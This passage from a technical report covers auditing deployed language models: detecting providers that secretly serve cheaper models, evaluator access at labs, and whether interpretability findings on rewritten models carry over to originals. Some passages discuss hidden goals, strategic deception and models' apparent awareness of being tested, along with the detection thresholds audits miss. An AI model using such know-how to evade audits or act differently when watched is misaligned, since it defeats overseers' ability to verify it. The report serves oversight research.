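Forcing the same tokens in both runs keeps them comparable even where rounding would have changed which token was chosen. Guo and colleagues measure distance as half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, the distance between (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is 0.1. The table gives their results for a provider that claims to run a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in 16-bit format.

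| What the provider really runs | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The 16-bit model, as claimed | 0.017% | Fewer than 0.001% (estimated) |
| The same model in 8-bit format | 1.7% | 5–10% |
| A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters | 11% | 42–99% |

Auditing a single request often fails to detect the 8-bit version, but the chance of detection grows with the number of requests. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test flags 1% of those, each request has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, and about 3,000 requests give a 95% chance of at least one flag. To avoid accusing honest providers, Guo and colleagues act only on four or more flags a day. By their estimate, the chance of catching such a provider is then at least 30% a day, so the provider is very unlikely to go undetected for a month.

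The guarantee covers only providers that cheat to save money and do so on at least 10% of requests. If a provider swapped in the 8-billion-parameter model on only one request in 10,000, an auditor would need to check roughly 30,000 to 71,000 requests, depending on the type of question, to have a 95% chance of getting even one flag.

The commitment also doesn't show that the provider committed to the model the auditor rewrote. The auditor can check this by recomputing the commitment from the supplied weights, but needs the provider to reveal the random number used to create it.

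Recording the scores slows the service by at most 1%. Producing a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request, which is practical because so few requests need one. Guo and colleagues describe the system as working without trusted hardware, but their prototype computes its proofs inside a trusted execution environment. Purely mathematical proofs could replace the trusted hardware but would take much more computation.

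### Who has the access these checks need

The checks require different kinds of access.

| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Comparing hashes | The supplied file and the file on the server, or trustworthy hashes of both |
| Rebuilding the quantized file | The source weights, the importance matrix and the build record |
| Attested audit | A company that runs its model on suitable hardware |
| Model equality testing | Ordinary use of the service and samples from a reference model |
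| IMMACULATE | Ordinary use of the service and a provider that records scores and produces proofs |

For models with public weights, anyone can compare hashes, and can rebuild a quantized file if its publisher has released everything else the rebuild needs. For other models, these checks depend on the developer. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, outside evaluators of the most advanced models mostly test them before release through external interfaces. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final version through such an interface, which lets evaluators test the model's answers but not hash its weights.

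Some evaluators have since gained more access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the team's six members have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories, including information about model architectures. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

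OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms under which the assessors' access depends on what each evaluation needs and can include model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

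An assessor who receives a checkpoint file can hash it and rewrite the model it contains. To show that users get the same model, the assessor would also need the file on the production servers and the serving software's settings, or attestations that cover both.

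## Which audit findings carry over to the original model

Once an auditor has confirmed that users get the original model, there is still a list of findings about the rewritten one to deal with. Some of them may be false of the original. What the auditor has to check depends on the type of finding:

- A behaviour on a given input, such as a harmful answer to one prompt. Running the original on the same input settles the question.
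- An absence of behaviour, such as never giving that answer. This needs an exact rewrite, or a proven bound on the difference between the two models over all the relevant inputs.
- An internal mechanism, such as a step in which the model works out a fact. This needs a correspondence map, to locate the step in the original, and an intervention there that has the expected effect.
- A response to later changes, such as fine-tuning or quantization. This needs a test on the original's own weights, even if the rewrite is exact.

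### Behaviours that an auditor finds or fails to find

Suppose an auditor studies the pruned and retrained version of the small network from earlier and reports outputs above 5 at (3, 1) and (2, 2). The original network returns 8 at (3, 1) and 4 at (2, 2), so only the first finding carries over.

If an auditor uses the rewritten model only to find inputs to try, it doesn't have to be faithful to the original. A poor rewrite wastes the auditor's time, but it can't lead to a false finding as long as the auditor runs every input on the original. With a chatbot, the auditor should use the deployed system's prompt and template, and run each input several times because the answers vary at random.

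An auditor cannot show that the original model never does something just by running it, no matter how many times. That requires one of the proofs described earlier, and the existing bounds for transcoders are too local to support a claim about what a chatbot will never tell its users. Without a proof, the auditor can only report an upper limit on how often the behavior occurs.

Auditors may also be tempted to draw conclusions from not finding an explanation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss a tool made of two adapted copies of a language model. One copy turns an internal vector into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who takes the descriptions for the model's true thoughts will clear the model if none of them looks suspicious.

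The tool's developers recommend checking the descriptions by other methods. This works for ordinary behaviour, but Šekrst and Geld point out that for hidden goals and strategic deception, researchers know the right answer only for models in which they planted the behaviour themselves. Finding nothing suspicious in a readable version of a model is therefore weak evidence that the original is safe.

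### Equal functions that train and round differently

A network with a single neuron and two weights is enough to show that an exact rewrite can respond differently to later changes:

y = a·ReLU(w·x)

With (a, w) = (1, 1) or (0.4, 2.5), the product a·w is 1, so both versions return x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second version is a rescaled copy of the first.

Now train each version for one step on the input x = 1 with a target of 0. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. Both versions return 1, so they start with the same error. The gradient is w for the weight a, and a for the weight w, which gives the update

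a → a − 0.1·w

w → w − 0.1·a

The first version ends up with the weights 0.9 and 0.9, whose product is 0.81. The second ends up with 0.15 and 2.46, whose product is 0.369.

| Output at x = 1 | (a, w) = (1, 1) | (a, w) = (0.4, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 1 | 1 |
| After one training step | 0.81 | 0.369 |
| After rounding the weights to integers instead | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying out the update shows where the difference comes from. The new product is

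(a − 0.1·w)·(w − 0.1·a) = 1.01·a·w − 0.1·(a² + w²).

The function determines a·w but not a² + w², which is 2 in the first version and 6.41 in the second. Rounding the weights makes the two versions compute different functions, because 0.4 becomes 0 and the neuron then contributes nothing.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how much fine-tuning it takes before a chatbot stops refusing dangerous requests. A test on a rescaled copy could give the wrong answer, even though the copy refuses the same requests at first. Splitting neurons causes a similar problem. If two subunits divide a neuron's weights between them, each part gets the full update the original weight would get at every step of plain gradient descent, so their sum moves twice as far.

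Reordering neurons is safer, because a neuron's position in the list doesn't affect how it trains. Rotating the residual stream is safe under plain gradient descent, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. But developers usually train language models with optimizers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, so a rotated copy drifts from the original during training. The rotated copy also rounds differently, as the experiments with 4-bit models showed.

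*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophy paper led by Thomas Icard, reaches a similar conclusion about explanations in general. To predict what a system will do after further learning, we need to know something about how it learns, which an account of its present behaviour doesn't provide.

### The model-organism argument

Researchers disagree most about mechanisms. Šekrst and Geld compare a replacement model to a model organism, a species such as the mouse that biologists study because it is easier to work with than the species they want to understand. They argue that in both cases researchers draw conclusions from a similarity they rarely test. People usually judge a replacement model by whether its outputs match the original's, but two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The readable parts of the replacement might therefore correspond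 to nothing in the original.

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, with error terms that make its output match the original model's exactly on one prompt. They acknowledge that it may still use a different mechanism, and they call it mechanistically faithful only to the extent that it responds to perturbations as the original does.

The main reply to Šekrst and Geld is therefore that researchers can intervene on the original. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku:

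1. They gave the model the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct route exists alongside this one.
2. In the original model, they suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital produced answers that weren't capitals.
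3. They repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The original model answered "Sacramento".

The swap's effect is good evidence that the original model goes through a step about the state. If the graph had been wrong about that step, the swap would probably have had some other effect. Lindsey and colleagues also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the results, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit them.

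The procedure guarantees some of the agreement with the graph in the earlier layers, because it holds features there at their altered values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer. The Dallas case shows that a mechanism can carry over, but not how often this happens. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

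An intervention is more convincing when the proposed mechanism also implies where the intervention should fail. In another experiment, Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph suggested that the model had picked out candidate rhymes at the line break, before writing the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green" at each position in turn. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. If the "green" feature made the word "green" more likely wherever it was active, intervening at other positions should have changed the probability too.

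### What is left of the objection

Šekrst and Geld call intervention the best available standard and accept that the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model. But they argue that the manipulated features still belong to the replacement. The transcoder determines which directions the researchers can intervene on, and the original may divide up its computation differently.

The labels are another source of doubt. Šekrst and Geld imagine an internal state that is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It could represent Texas, those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. More prompts can help separate these readings, because a state that represents Texas should also be active for a small Texan town and inactive for Atlanta.

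For some labels, it is harder to find prompts that separate the readings. Researchers have used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that a model believes it is being tested. When they made prompts more realistic or steered the model away from this awareness, the signs changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. The experiments show that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't show that it is a belief.

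Šekrst and Geld recommend that reports separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains what it does. An auditor could do much the same with any mechanism by reporting the intervention and its effect as the finding and the label as an interpretation.

### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction turns the Dallas swap into a general test of whether a network follows a particular algorithm. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of adding two-digit numbers. The usual algorithm has a variable that records whether to carry a one. The variable is 1 for 27 + 64, which gives 91, and 0 for 18 + 11. If that 0 is copied into the first sum, the algorithm returns 81.

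If a network adds in this way, some part of its internal state should act as the carry. Copying that part from a run on 18 + 11 into a run on 27 + 64 should make the network answer 81, as the algorithm does after the same swap. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, as the percentage of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

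The right part to copy is hard to find because networks rarely store a variable in its own set of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether they show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Geiger and colleagues suspected that the network first judged each pair and then compared the two judgements. No group of neurons corresponded to either judgement, but after the researchers rotated the vector of neuron values, the two judgements appeared on separate coordinates.

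The test uses an alignment map φ, a reversible rule that expresses a layer's values in new coordinates. φ is a correspondence map between a network and an algorithm. The researcher applies φ to that layer's values in two runs of the network, copies one or more coordinates from one run to the other, and applies the reverse of φ before the network continues. Researchers usually train φ to make as many of these swaps as possible succeed.

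### Maps that fit too much

The main objection to causal abstraction is that a flexible enough map can make almost any network match almost any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map φ can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer retains all the information about the input and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

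Experiments show this also happens in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Pythia language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% when the map was complex. Because these models don't solve the task, the map can't have revealed how they solve it.

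Linear maps, such as rotations, were much better at telling the models apart. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect match only after the model had been trained. An auditor who uses an alignment map should therefore choose a simple one and also test it on a copy of the model with random weights.

An audit can find mechanisms that don't exist even when it uses only linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues take a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are" and add one neuron, which records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the new model is an exact rewrite of the old one, and gender has no effect on its choice of verb.

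To see how the test can go wrong, suppose the new neuron holds −2 for a man and 2 for a woman. Another direction holds −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model writes "are" when this second number is positive. The two sentences begin like this:

- "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), so the model writes "is".
- "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1), so the model also writes "is".

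An alignment map can use the diagonal halfway between the two directions as one of its coordinates. Copying the diagonal part of the woman's vector into the man's adds 2 to both numbers, which gives (0, 1), and the model now writes "are". By this test, the model follows the absurd rule that women take plural verbs, although the neuron that records gender isn't connected to anything.

The original model lacks the extra neuron, so an auditor who repeated the swap there would find nothing to copy. That is a reason to intervene on the original even when the rewrite is exact. But trained models often have directions that separate inputs by gender even without such a neuron. Sutter and colleagues made gender control the verb in an ordinary 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

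The same thing probably happened with a more plausible mechanism. Earlier work had failed to find the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B using rotations, but the more flexible map seemed to find it. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two directions that the map used, the model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random directions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on the map's two directions, though it isn't proof, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The researchers could also train a map that used the supposed carry to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which no real carry would do.

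Looking at the geometry may also help distinguish genuine findings from spurious ones. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the direction that separates singular from plural subjects is also the one that changes the verb. In the two spurious cases, the separating direction was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

Researchers have argued before about whether results like these are mistakes. Makelov and colleagues called a related effect an "interpretability illusion" and proposed a method to detect it. Wu and colleagues reply that this method also rejects correct explanations. Their example is a network whose three hidden units hold (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit alone carries the signal. Copying the third unit from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. The method first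 removes the part of the copied direction that has no effect on the output by itself. The output then reaches only 1.8, so the method classifies the third unit as an illusion.

Wu and colleagues are right that the check is too strict, but their argument doesn't justify the gender example, where the swap connects two concepts that the model keeps separate.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defends the theory differently. It accepts that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements any algorithm that fits the task, because even a strange map gives real control over the network's outputs. But it argues that not all of these matches are explanatory, since a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs. The paper cites work by Huang and colleagues, in which mechanisms found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle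 variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. An auditor can apply the same standard by fitting the map on one set of prompts and testing the mechanism on prompts of a different form.

### Comparing two models without describing their mechanism

Causal abstraction needs a candidate algorithm to test, and for most behaviours of language models nobody has written one. Sun and Toneva ask the simpler question of whether two models work in the same way, without specifying what that way is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other, and they use causal abstraction to define "implements".

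Their test, called Congruity, works as follows for models A and B:

1. Find parts of each model that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and alter them to make variants.
2. Take two variants of A and one of B. Check whether the first variant of A is closer to its sibling or to the variant of B. Two models are close if a linear map can turn the internal vectors of each into those of the other.
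3. Do the same with the roles of A and B reversed, and repeat both comparisons many times.

If A and B work the same way, the sibling should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the sibling is always closer, the score is 0. If it is closer in 120 of 200 comparisons, the score is 0.8.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on their 600 number-checking transformers, which implement six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of models that use the same procedure scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures, so the score also reflects how much two procedures have in common.

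Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on sentences in which one person gives something to another. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two cross-family pairs scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

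An auditor could measure how similar the internal vectors of an original model and its replacement are, but a high score would be hard to interpret. The replacement's transcoders learn to reproduce the output of each MLP, so the two models' vectors will be similar whether or not the transcoders' features match anything in the original. A low score would be more informative, because it would show that the models differ even by this lenient measure.

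The auditor also has to decide in advance how detailed the comparison should be. Sun and Toneva prove that if the auditor leaves this open, any two models with the same outputs count as equivalent. Very permissive alignment maps cause much the same problem, and in both cases a finding of equivalence gives no information about mechanisms.

### Findings by type of rewrite

The table applies the four conditions to the main types of rewrite. "Carries over" allows for rounding error, which the auditor can check by running both models.

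| Rewrite | Behaviour on a given input | Absence of behaviour | Internal mechanism | Response to later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over, because matching interventions have the same effect | Carries over for training; test quantization on the original |
| Rescaling neurons or rotating the residual stream | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over once the auditor translates the intervention | Test the original |
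| Splitting neurons | Carries over | Carries over | Intervene on the matching weights and test the labels, since a random division is also exact | Test the original |
| Exact decision diagram | Carries over | Carries over | Little to test, because each leaf merges all the neurons | Test the original |
| Shortened program | Run the original | Needs a proven bound | Intervene on the matching attention heads and MLPs | Test the original |
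| Pruning or fine-tuning | Run the original | Needs a proven bound | Repeat the intervention on the same units in the original | Test the original |
| Distillation | Run the original | Needs a proven bound, which is practical only for small networks | No correspondence map, unless training adds one | Test the original |
| Transcoders and replacement models | Run the original | Needs a bound for the whole model; existing ones cover single layers | Intervene on the original along the feature's direction | Test the original |
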